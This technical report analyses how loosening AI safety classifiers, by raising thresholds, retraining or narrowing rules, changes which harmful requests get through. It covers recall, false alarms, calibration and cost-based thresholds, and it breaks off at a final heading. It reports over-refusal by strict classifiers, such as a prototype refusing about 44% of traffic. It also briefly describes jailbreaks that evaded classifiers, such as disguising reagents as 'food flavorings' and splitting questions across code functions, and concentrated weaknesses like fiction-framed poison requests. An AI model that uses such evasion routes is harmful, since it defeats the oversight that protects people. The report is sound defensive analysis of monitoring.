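# Where residual risk moves when safety classifiers are tuned to be less conservative

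## Safety classifiers, their two errors and residual risk

A safety classifier is a model that scores a request to an AI system, or the system's output, for harm and flags it when the score reaches a set threshold. Companies that offer AI systems to the public run these classifiers alongside the main model, which answers the user. They aim to stop requests for help with things like weapons or cyberattacks, as well as harmful answers that the main model gives despite its training to refuse. No classifier sorts perfectly. A conservative one flags content even when the signs of harm are weak, so it also flags a good deal that is harmless. A company may decide to loosen it, that is, to change it so that it flags harmless content less often, but this usually lets through some harmful cases that the stricter classifier would have stopped. How much harm results depends on which cases they are.

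### What a classifier reads and what it returns

Classifiers differ in how much of a conversation they read. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two built at Anthropic. The input classifier read the user's request. The output classifier read the answer as the main model produced it and scored it again after every token (a word or piece of a word). The system cut the answer off as soon as a score passed the threshold.

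Classifying the request and the answer separately left a gap that attackers exploited. Some told the main model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so the answer looked harmless to a classifier that did not have the instruction as input. Others split a harmful question across the functions of a computer program, and the input classifier did not recognise it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request. Testers working for bounties found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the old pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The second rate is about half the first, but the comparison is rough because the second rate is based on only two weaknesses.

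A probe is a classifier that scores the main model's activations, the internal numbers the model already computes as it writes, instead of reading text. It adds almost no computation. In this report, "guard model" means a classifier that reads text, and "monitor" means either a guard model or a probe. In their final system, Cunningham and colleagues ran a probe on all traffic. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a guard model, and a weighted average of the two scores then determined whether the system refused. Because the first stage only escalates exchanges, it can raise many false alarms without users noticing.

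OpenAI also screens content in stages. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that first picks out conversations touching on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A second model then places the content in a list of threats and blocks what is high-risk. For the riskier uses, classifiers on the main model's activations can also pause an answer partway while a separate check determines whether to block it.

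Whatever its design, a safety classifier produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it flags an item. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, describe a guard model that returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm. By default, it flags an item when any score reaches 0.5. They advise owners to treat 0.5 as a starting point and choose their own threshold using a labelled sample of their conversations. Owners can also set a different threshold for each category.

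### What happens to flagged content

When a classifier flags a request, the system can refuse it or, more mildly, fall back to a less capable model that answers instead. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes how this worked when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. Classifiers checked every request, and if they blocked one, the developer's program received a refusal unless the developer had asked for fallback to Claude Opus 4.8. With fallback on, if a classifier blocked Fable partway through an answer, Opus 4.8 continued from where Fable had stopped.

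OpenAI gives users more say in what happens after a request is flagged. Its help page describes a notice that a request needs additional safety checks, after which the answer either arrives late or is replaced by the message "This content can't be shown". Where the option appears, the user can retry with a faster, weaker model. A series of risky-looking requests can also trigger extra checks on every request from the same account for a while, including those unrelated to biology or cybersecurity.

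Flags can also go to people. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it sends a small trained team the conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt others. The team can ban the account and, if the threat is imminent and serious, refer the case to the police. Ovalle and colleagues envision using flags to review conversation logs after the fact. A false alarm then takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time and doesn't affect the user, whereas a mistaken refusal denies the user an answer.

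### Two errors, and the numbers that measure them

A safety classifier can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a harmless case that it flags, and a miss is a harmful case that it does not flag. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Prevalence is the share of all cases in the traffic that are harmful, and it does not depend on which classifier is used.

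Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, a prevalence of 0.1%. Its owner replaces a conservative classifier with a looser one. These figures are invented for illustration.

| | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Harmful requests flagged | 950 | 900 |
| Misses | 50 | 100 |
| False alarms | 19,980 | 4,995 |
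| Share of flags that are correct | 4.5% | 15.3% |

False alarms fall by 75% and misses double. An owner who reports only one of these changes gives a lopsided picture. Comparing the changes in percentage points is also misleading, because the two rates have very different denominators. A drop of 1.5 points in the false-alarm rate spares 14,985 harmless requests, while a drop of 5 points in recall adds 50 misses. The owner has accepted one extra miss for about every 300 harmless requests that now go through.

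The owner could not have lowered the false-alarm rate without also lowering recall by moving the threshold alone, except by luck. A higher threshold can only remove flags, so recall and the false-alarm rate each either fall or stay the same. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate, with one point for each possible threshold. A better classifier has a higher curve, with more recall at the same false-alarm rate.

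*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports a test on 105 harmful requests that the main model had answered, with false alarms measured on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. As the permitted false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 10%, the recall of an off-the-shelf guard model rose from zero to 68%, and that of a version with further training rose from 47% to 98%. Retraining can therefore change the trade-off between missed harmful requests and false alarms.

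Owners often set a limit on false alarms and maximize recall within it. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most attacks, subject to several caps. One cap limited the increase in the false-alarm rate on longer WildChat conversations to half a percentage point.

Classifiers that perform similarly at their default settings can perform differently when the share of harmless requests they may flag is limited. Ovalle and colleagues compared their guard model, Iris, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose language model that they prompted to judge requests. The two had nearly the same F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, at 88.8% and 88.5%. When each could flag at most 5% of harmless requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. DeepSeek's scores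 cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves little room for small threshold adjustments, so raising the threshold enough to meet the limit also discards many correct flags.

All such recall figures come from test sets, so they are limited evidence of recall on live traffic. False alarms tend to draw complaints, but misses don't, so counting misses requires someone to review content that the classifier passed. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that its monitoring system has a recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. It measured these on deliberately hard test sets that mix borderline cases from real use with synthetic ones, so neither figure is the recall in ordinary use. The labels are also uncertain. Most of the harm labels behind Iris came from a jury of language models, which agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses.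 The five-point difference in recall in the example is smaller than that disagreement.

### Low prevalence and the pressure to loosen

Even the old classifier, with 95% recall and a false-alarm rate of only 2%, was wrong in more than 95 of every 100 flags. This follows from low prevalence. With p for prevalence, R for recall and F for the false-alarm rate,

share of flags that are correct = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

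When p is tiny, harmless cases are so common that false flags can outnumber correct ones even if the classifier flags only a small fraction of harmless cases and catches nearly all the harmful ones. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) applies the formula to detectors of AI-made images. At 1% prevalence, with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, about 48% of flags are correct. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) does the same for essays, using an example in which AI wrote 100 of 10,000. A detector with 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 95 of the AI essays and 495 that people wrote, so about 16% of its flags are correct. If AI had written half the essays, 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Doctors know this problem from screening for rare diseases, and *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies it to courts that try to predict rare violence.

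Harmful use of chatbots is rare in this sense. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain some sign of suicidal thoughts or intent. It warns that estimates for such rare events are sensitive to the method of measurement. At a prevalence of 0.05%, about one in 43 flags from the old classifier in the example would be correct.

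A conservative classifier mostly burdens people who meant no harm. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to attackers to test refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate they called impractical. A later version, with a different and narrower set of rules, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues' production system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives this figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. The distinction matters at a level this low because the false-alarm rate can hardly be above 0.05% but could be well below it if a fair share of the flags were correct.

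Some owners deliberately start with strict classifiers and plan to loosen them later. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, which sent users with harmless questions to a weaker model. Two months later, a revised classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). OpenAI likewise said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intends, and that it would keep adjusting them to reduce needless interruptions.

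### Residual risk

Residual risk is the expected harm from the cases a classifier misses, which is the number of misses multiplied by the average expected harm per miss. Counting misses is not enough to measure it, because some misses do more harm than others. The harm is expected, not certain, because the main model may still refuse the request or the user may be unable to use the answer.

OpenAI and Anthropic both reason this way. OpenAI writes in the GPT-5.6 card that it worries less about one response getting past one layer of safeguards than about repeated help, because someone building a biological weapon would probably need tailored advice over many steps. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) ranks jailbreaks (tricks that get a request past the safeguards) from minor ones that unlock only content that is very likely harmless to universal ones that unlock a whole class of harmful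 behaviour.

In the example of a million requests, the table shows the number of misses before and after, but not how harmful they are. If each of the original 50 misses does one unit of expected harm, the residual risk is 50. If the 50 added misses do a tenth of a unit each, the total rises to 55, which most owners would accept for 14,985 fewer false alarms. If they do ten units each, the total rises to 550, even though recall is 90% in both cases.

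The table also doesn't show which kinds of harmful requests account for the added misses. Suppose the 1,000 harmful requests divide evenly into ten kinds, and the old classifier caught 95 of the 100 in each. The new one might miss five more of every kind, which would lower recall to 90% for each. Or all 50 added misses might be of one kind, such as questions about poisons worded as fiction. Recall would then drop from 95% to 45% for that kind and stay at 95% for the other nine. Anyone who learned of this weakness could get an answer more often than not. Overall recall would be 90% in both cases, so it would not reveal the weakness.

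A newly missed case is a harmful case that the old classifier flagged and the new one passes. If the owner only raised the threshold, there are exactly 50 of them in the example. If the owner retrained the classifier, there could be more, because the new one may catch some requests that the old one missed. Newly missed cases are concentrated if a few kinds of harmful case account for far more of them than their share of all harmful cases, and diffuse if each kind's share of them roughly matches its share of all harmful cases. When an owner loosens a real classifier, are the newly missed cases concentrated or diffuse?

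## Three ways to loosen a classifier and which cases each releases

The owner of a classifier can loosen it by raising the threshold without changing the model, by retraining the model, or by narrowing the rules that define what counts as harmful. All three can lower recall by the same amount and still let through very different requests. A higher threshold lets through mostly borderline cases, because the classifier should still give obvious ones high scores. Retraining is less reliably limited to borderline cases, and narrower rules often let through obvious ones too.

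### Raising the threshold

Suppose a classifier flags every request that scores 0.5 or more, and its owner raises the threshold to 0.7. This releases the requests that score at least 0.5 but less than 0.7, a range called the score band, and flags no new ones. In the example of a million requests, the band contains 15,035 requests, of which only 50 are harmful. An owner who has kept the scores can read a sample of the band before changing the threshold.

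Every newly missed case is therefore one that the old classifier scored as marginal, but the request itself may be clearly harmful. A plain request for help with a poison might score 0.55 only because it uses slang that was rare in the training data. Guard models can also make errors with high confidence. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate guard models tested, misclassified examples with more than 90% confidence substantially more often than LLaDA-Guard, the model that the paper introduces.

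Which cases count as marginal also depends on the threshold. One guard model in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* was trained without ordinary harmless text. Its only harmless examples were safe requests that contained a harm-related word, and it gave 7 to 11% of ordinary WildChat prompts a score near 1. Keeping false alarms within the limit meant raising the threshold to 0.9995, so a harmful request scoring 0.999 would pass, and recall fell to 40%.

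The new flags are a subset of the old ones only if the scores stay fixed, and sometimes they change. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, studied general-purpose language models that read a written policy and judge whether an AI agent acted safely. When they reran identical prompts at the most repeatable setting, 0.7% to 6.8% of pairs of verdicts disagreed, depending on the model. Updating the main model can also change a probe's scores, because it changes the activations the probe reads. In the tests reported in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), the probe and its threshold stayed fixed while the main model changed. In the worst of seven updates, the share of safe prompts flagged rose from 5.3% to 48%.

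Customers who rent a classifier may not know that its scores have changed. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the output of many language models with a newer version of Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier that its provider often retrains, and the ranking of the models changed. A customer who raises the threshold on such a service may also get a retrained classifier.

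### Retraining

Retraining gives every request a new score. A request that the old classifier scored at 0.95 may now score 0.3 and pass, and one that it missed may now score above the threshold. Suppose the owner in the example retrains the classifier instead of raising its threshold, and recall again falls from 95% to 90%. The new classifier misses 80 harmful requests that the old one caught and catches 30 that the old one missed.

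| Harmful requests | New classifier flags | New classifier passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier flags | 870 | 80 | 950 |
| Old classifier passes | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The totals are the same as for the raised threshold, where the four inner cells would be 900, 50, 0 and 50. Anyone who sees only the two recall figures will count 50 extra misses in both cases and overlook the other 30 newly missed requests here. The 30 newly caught requests offset 30 of the newly missed ones only if they are about as harmful.

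McNemar's test uses this table to check whether a difference in recall could be chance. It ignores the 870 requests that both classifiers flag and the 20 that both pass, since these don't favour either classifier. If the two really had the same recall, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b newly missed cases and c newly caught ones, the test statistic is

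(b − c)² / (b + c)

and chance alone pushes it above 3.84 about 5% of the time. Here it is 50² / 110, or about 22.7, so the fall in recall is almost certainly real. A small test set might not reveal it. With 100 harmful requests in the same proportions, the owner would find 8 newly missed and 3 newly caught, and eleven coin tosses give eight or more heads about 11% of the time.

The test also can't detect newly missed requests if the classifier newly catches just as many. With 80 harmful requests newly missed and 80 others newly caught, for example, the statistic would be zero. An owner who cares about newly missed requests has to look at their number, b.

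Published before-and-after figures rarely include the paired table, so they don't show how many prompts changed in each direction. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) describes a small safety classifier retrained with 19,118 added examples covering fraud, false claims of authority and attacks through software tools. The retraining was not meant to loosen the classifier, but its recall on HEx-PHI, a set of 296 harmful prompts, fell from 91.6% to 88.5%, a net loss of about nine prompts. The recall figures would be the same whether the new version newly missed nine prompts and caught none of the old misses, or newly missed 30 and newly caught 21. Chance would produce a drop at least that large only once in 512 times in the first case, but about 13% of the time in the second.

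### Churn and negative flips

Engineers who update any kind of model have the same problem. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) studies "churn", the share of cases on which an old and a new model disagree. If the old model is 90% accurate and the new one 91%, churn can be as low as 1%, when the new model only corrects errors, or as high as 19%, when the two have no errors in common.

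Two models can be compared with little labelling by running both on a large unlabelled collection and having people label only the cases where they disagree. This would work for a safety classifier, but harmful requests are so rare that nearly all the disagreements would be false alarms the owner meant to remove. The rate of disagreement on live traffic, or churn, is therefore a poor guide to how many harmful requests the looser classifier misses.

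*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines a more useful measure, the negative flip rate, as the share of all test cases that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. For a safety classifier, these negative flips include every newly missed case and every harmless request that only the new classifier flags. Among the 1,000 harmful requests in the retraining example, the rate is 8%. Some later work divides by the cases the old model got right, which would make it 8.4%.

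Negative flips are common even when accuracy does not change. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of images, which implies a negative flip rate of about 5.2%. When they doubled the training data, starting from the old model's weights lowered the rate only a little, from 3.98% for a model trained from scratch to 3.28%. A guard model with 95% recall has less room for such flips, because its new misses cannot exceed the 5% of harmful cases it misses in total.

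The closest evidence for safety classifiers comes from Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*. They trained a toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a published reference model. At least two of the 35 gave conflicting labels to about 30% of texts, though two versions picked at random would conflict far less often, and the test sets were deliberately difficult. The conflicts affected 38% of statements about race but 20% of misogynistic or misandrist ones. So retraining, even without any intent to loosen the classifier, could concentrate newly missed cases in some kinds of content.

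When a language model serves as the classifier, the size of an update seems to affect how many correct judgments are lost. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studies models that grade how well search results match a query. New versions lost correct grades at a rate of 22.6% from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0, 6.7% from Llama 3 to 3.1, and 2.3% from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. The Llama update nearly doubled the study's improvement measure but still lost some grades that the older version had right.

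 That measure is the share of grades that exactly match the reference grades.

### Whether flipped cases are borderline

Cases near the old boundary flip more often than others, but many other cases flip too. Yan and colleagues found that flipped images had relatively high uncertainty on average, but uncertainty did not clearly separate them from the rest. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five language model updates. They tested whether the old model's low confidence predicted which of its correctly answered questions the new model would get wrong. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped case had lower confidence than a randomly chosen unflipped one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

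Across the five updates, the score ranged from 0.74 to 0.84 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, from 0.54 to 0.68 on GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems, and from 0.44 to 0.64 on HumanEval, which has programming problems. The multiple-choice result is probably the best guide, because a safety verdict is also a single choice between a few options. Even on MMLU-Pro, the model was more confident on the flipped case than on the case it was compared with in roughly a sixth to a quarter of comparisons.

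Cases that flip on retraining are not always hard for people. Gomez and colleagues found that their toxicity classifiers disagreed about some texts on which every human annotator agreed. The old classifier's scores are a weak guide to what retraining will release, so an owner who wants to know should run the new classifier on labelled cases. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) supports this. On all eight of its chemistry datasets, comparing two trained models predicted which cases would flip on retraining better than one model's uncertainty did.

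### Reducing negative flips

Most remedies use distillation, which trains the new model to imitate the old one as well as to fit the labels. Cormier and colleagues replaced training labels with a blend of the true label and the old model's prediction wherever that prediction was right. This generally reduced churn by about 20%, and by 46% in the best case. Yan and colleagues penalised the new model for departing from the old one's outputs, with six times the weight on examples the old model had classified correctly. The negative flip rate fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose from 30.29% to 30.47%.

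This weighting suits an owner who wants to loosen a classifier, because it protects the old classifier's correct flags more strongly than its false alarms. But in Yan and colleagues' test, it removed flips at almost the same rate at every level of uncertainty, so it does not confine the remaining flips to borderline cases.

The owner can also set an explicit limit on the negative flip rate. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes an earlier method that sets such a cap and then approximates it with a distillation penalty. For a safety classifier, the cap could apply to harmful examples alone. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) deals with models that gain new categories, which can crowd the old ones and flip even confident predictions. Its training method keeps the old categories further from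 the boundary, and it cut the negative flip rate from 14.04% to 9.26% on one image benchmark.

Averaging models reduces the role of chance in training. When Yan and colleagues replaced the old and new models with groups of 16 models each, the rate fell to 1.70%, but this took many times as much computation. *RAGFlip* (2026) mentions a method that needs less computation, which blends the weights of the old and new models into a single model.

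Another option is to keep both the old and new models running. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023) combines the two models' predictions into one. Sheng and Lu sent the 10% of questions that looked riskiest back to the old model, but only one of the three updates they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. The simplest combination for a safety classifier would flag a request if either version flags it. That would prevent every newly missed case but also keep every old false alarm, so the classifier would be no looser than before.

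### Narrowing the rules

The third way to loosen a classifier is to change what counts as harmful, as Meta did in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026. In the example, suppose the owner drops a rule that covers 50 of the 1,000 harmful requests, all of which the old classifier caught. The new classifier passes those 50 and otherwise behaves as before. Its recall is 94.7% under the new rules (900 of 950), almost the same as the original 95%, but only 90% under the old rules (900 of 1,000).

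The old classifier may have scored all 50 of these requests at 0.99, so they need not be borderline. They are also concentrated in the content that the dropped rule covered. Whether they add to residual risk depends on how harmful they are, which rewriting a rule doesn't change. If the owner was right that the rule covered harmless content, the risk stays the same.

Sometimes the owner keeps all the categories but blocks only clearer or more serious harm. The guard model in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has a "Controversial" label for content whose safety depends on context or policy. An owner can loosen the filter by counting that label as safe, which releases these debatable cases.

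Weng and colleagues tested a similar change by giving five language models a strict policy and then a lenient one that covered the same kinds of harm. Between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. Across all five models, 515 verdicts went from unsafe to safe and only one went the other way, so the lenient policy flagged almost nothing that the strict one hadn't. The high rates partly reflect the sample, which came from a pool where half the cases were ambiguous, compared with about 10% in the full benchmark. But one model changed its verdict on 141 of 200 cases, so if half of the 200 were ambiguous, at least 41 of the changes were on clear cases. Some of those clear cases may have been harmless ones that the strict policy had wrongly flagged.

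Classifiers also don't follow rule changes exactly. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) gave models a list of rules and some content that broke them, then deleted only the broken rules. The verdict should have changed to safe every time. It did in 82% of cases for a general model that reasoned first, 64% for the same model without reasoning, and 36% for DynaGuard, a guard model built to follow custom rules. Reordering the rules also changed verdicts and lowered DynaGuard's accuracy by 7.4 points. An owner who deletes one rule may therefore keep many of the false alarms it caused and get new misses under the remaining rules.

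Changing what the rules apply to can release far more cases than dropping a single rule. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examines how seven models answered harmless and malicious prompts, with almost 42,000 answers in all. Even when a prompt was labelled malicious, the answer was safe at least 93% of the time. If an owner switches to counting only harmful responses, not harmful requests, most of the earlier hits no longer count towards recall. Many of them posed little risk with those models, but more would lead to harm with a main model that refuses less often.

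The labels used to measure recall also depend on the rules. *CourtGuard* (2026) checked public test sets against written safety policies and required three people to agree on each correction. This changed 14.67% of the labels in BeaverTails and 14.44% in ToxicChat. An owner who narrows the rules can still find the released cases by running the old and new classifiers on the same requests with the old labels. The owner can then judge separately how much harm each newly passed request could do.

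## What a miss costs and where the threshold should stand

An owner who moves a threshold implicitly judges how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the example of a million requests, loosening the classifier is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 300 times as bad as a false alarm. Decision theorists instead start with how bad each error is and derive the threshold from that.

### The threshold that minimises expected cost

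Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, c_FA the cost of a false alarm and c_miss the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FA. Passing the request has an expected cost of p × c_miss. Flagging costs no more than passing when

(1 − p) × c_FA ≤ p × c_miss

which rearranges to

p ≥ c_FA / (c_FA + c_miss)

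*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a general form of this rule that also accounts for the costs and benefits of correct decisions. If a miss is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.01, and the owner should flag a request that is 99% likely to be harmless. Banks do something similar when they decline a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Equal costs give a threshold of 0.5, which is the default in Iris. An owner who keeps that default and reads the scores as probabilities is treating the refusal of a homework question as equal in harm to answering a request for a poison.

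The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so the owner just has to say how many needless refusals would be as bad as one miss, without putting a sum of money on a poisoning. But both costs must be measured from the same baseline. Elkan criticises the costs given in a German loan dataset, which are 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid and 0 for refusing someone who would have defaulted. A refused loan leaves the bank with the same cash whoever applied, so the last two figures should be equal. For a safety classifier, a sensible baseline is what would happen if the system refused. The cost of a miss is then only the harm that the answer adds, which is small if the user could easily have found the same information elsewhere.

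The two costs also pick out a point on the ROC curve. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, show that two points on the graph have the same expected cost if the line between them has the slope

c_FA × (1 − prevalence) / (c_miss × prevalence)

In the example, harmless cases outnumber harmful ones by five to one. The slope is 5 if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 1/5 if a miss is 25 times as bad. A steep slope means extra false alarms are worth accepting only where they raise recall a lot.

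In the example of a million requests, going from the looser classifier to the conservative one buys 5 points of recall for 1.5 points of false alarms, a slope of 3.3. With a prevalence of 0.1% and a miss 99 times as costly as a false alarm, the break-even slope is 10.1, so the extra recall is too expensive and the owner should loosen. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much, the break-even slope is 1.0 and the owner should keep the conservative classifier. The totals, counted in false alarms, agree:

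| Cost of one miss | Total cost, old classifier | Total cost, new classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 99 false alarms | 24,930 | 14,895 |
| 1,000 false alarms | 69,980 | 104,995 |

### Capping an error rate instead

Many owners would rather not name a cost ratio. The Neyman-Pearson rule lets them cap one error rate and minimise the other. *Shift-adjusted Neyman–Pearson classifiers via single index modeling (SACSIM)* (Qiu, Zhao and Zheng, 2026) describes both versions for medical tests. A doctor can limit false alarms and maximise recall, or set a minimum recall and minimise false alarms. Sharma and colleagues used the first version to choose thresholds for Anthropic's classifiers.

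Either way, the best rule is still to flag everything above some probability of harm. A cap therefore implies a cost ratio, though the owner may never calculate it. The implied ratio also changes with prevalence, which the Neyman-Pearson rule leaves out. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* explains that the rule treats the prior probabilities as unknown.

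Suppose a new jailbreak spreads and the harmful share of requests rises from 0.1% to 1%. The false-alarm rate depends only on harmless requests, so an owner who sets the threshold by a cap on false alarms has no reason to move it. But an owner who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm now has reason to choose the conservative classifier, because the break-even slope has fallen from 10.1 to 1.0 and that classifier now has the lower expected loss.

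A cap on false alarms makes sense when reviewers can read only so many flags or users will tolerate only so many refusals, but it doesn't limit residual risk. A minimum recall limits the share of harmful requests that get through, though not how harmful those requests are.

### Misses that differ in cost

So far c_miss has been a single number, but misses can differ in how much harm they do. If the 50 newly missed requests in the example each do one unit of harm, they add 50 units to the residual risk. If 49 of them do one unit and the other does 10,000, they add 10,049 units, with the same recall, false-alarm rate and threshold. Suppose a unit of harm is as bad as 99 false alarms. The first batch is then as bad as 4,950 false alarms, while loosening the threshold avoids 14,985, a clear gain. The second batch is as bad as 994,851 false alarms, about 66 times the number avoided.

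A low score means that the classifier has found little evidence that a request is harmful. It doesn't measure how much harm would follow if the classifier is wrong. A vague question about growing a pathogen might score 0.02 and a crude insult 0.98, yet answering the question could be far more dangerous.

Reading a sample of the score band may not reveal the problem either. The band in the example holds 15,035 requests, so a reviewer who reads 1,000 of them at random has less than a 7% chance of seeing the one that matters.

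The remedy is to let the costs vary. For a request x, the owner should flag when

p(x) ≥ c_FA(x) / (c_FA(x) + c_miss(x))

so each case has its own threshold. Petrides and Verbeke (2020), in *Misclassification Cost-sensitive Ensemble Learning*, describe the same approach for card fraud, where a missed fraud costs the amount of the transaction. Elkan's version of that example has a bank that loses the full amount if it approves a fraud, earns 2% if it approves a legitimate payment, and gains or loses $20 by refusing a payment rightly or wrongly. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is at least 40%, but a $5,000 payment if it is at least 2.3%.

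The spread is much wider for safety classifiers. If an ordinary miss does as much harm as 99 false alarms, its threshold is 1%. A miss that does 10,000 times as much harm has a threshold of about one in a million, so no single threshold can suit both. An owner can partly address this by setting a separate threshold for each category of harm, as Iris allows, but a category like "weapons" still covers both pocket knives and nerve agents.

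Finding out what a miss would cost is harder. *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* (2001) proposes estimating both a cost and a probability for every case. It warns that the two may be related, and that the cases with known costs are not typical of the rest. Both warnings apply here. People planning something serious may word their requests more carefully and so get lower scores. The average harm per miss would then be higher in the score band than elsewhere. Owners also learn the cost of only those misses that somebody discovers.

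Errors may also matter less than their number suggests. In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Kang and Mussmann (2026) weighted each error by its cost and found that a model with a 5% error rate could have a weighted rate of only 1.8%, because most of its mistakes were on ambiguous cases. But they derived the costs from measures such as how evenly human annotators split, so borderline cases have low costs by definition. This is a reasonable way to measure how embarrassing a mistake is, but it would assign a low cost to an error on an ambiguous request about a pathogen, however much harm that error could do.

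Severity weighting can also look more effective than it is. In *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026), the cost of missed failures fell from 313 to 82 when a robot's warning system used severity weights, but most of the gain came from a more conservative threshold. At equal false-alarm rates, the system scored 0.986 for catching severe failures with severity weights and 0.984 with fixed weights. An owner can test whether severity weights help by comparing classifiers that raise the same number of false alarms.

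### Whether a score is a probability

The cost rule also assumes that scores are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of requests scored 0.2 are harmful. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested this on roughly 1,400 items from seven public test sets, half of them harmful. The usual measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence in its verdicts and the share of them that are right. This error averaged 0.13 for four guard models, on test sets that didn't overlap with their training data, and 0.205 for six general-purpose models. A gap of 13 points might be tolerable if the threshold is near 0.5, but it is far too large for an owner who wants to act on a 1% chance of harm.

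Good calibration and good detection don't always go together. Among the guard models, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm. In *Safety Reconstructed*, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard gave accurate verdicts but less reliable confidence scores, and even the best-calibrated model, LLaDA-Guard, had an average calibration error of 0.0875.

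All six general-purpose models in Hu's test were overconfident. Hu corrected this by dividing each model's log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), by a constant called a temperature, which cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The correction pulls every score towards 0.5 without moving any across it, so verdicts stay the same at a threshold of 0.5 but change a great deal at 0.01. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, which turn a raw score of 0.01 into a probability of 15% to 38%. An owner who applied the cost rule to the raw scores would pass many requests that the rule was meant to stop.

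Even the corrected scores are probabilities only for traffic that is half harmful. Elkan gives a formula for moving to a different prevalence. Written in terms of odds, p / (1 − p), it is

new odds = old odds × (odds of harm in new traffic) / (odds of harm in old traffic)

A calibrated score of 0.9 on a balanced test set means the odds of harm are 9 to 1. At a prevalence of 0.1%, those odds shrink by a factor of 999, and the probability of harm is only 0.9%. At the same prevalence, a threshold of 0.01 on live traffic corresponds to 0.91 on the balanced scale. A threshold that looks lax on a test set can therefore be as strict as the harms from misses and false alarms require, but we can't tell whether it is without knowing the prevalence the scores were calibrated to.

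Checking calibration at such low probabilities takes a lot of labelling. If requests scored 0.01 are harmful 1% of the time, reviewers have to read about 1,000 of them to find ten harmful ones.

### The same threshold on new traffic

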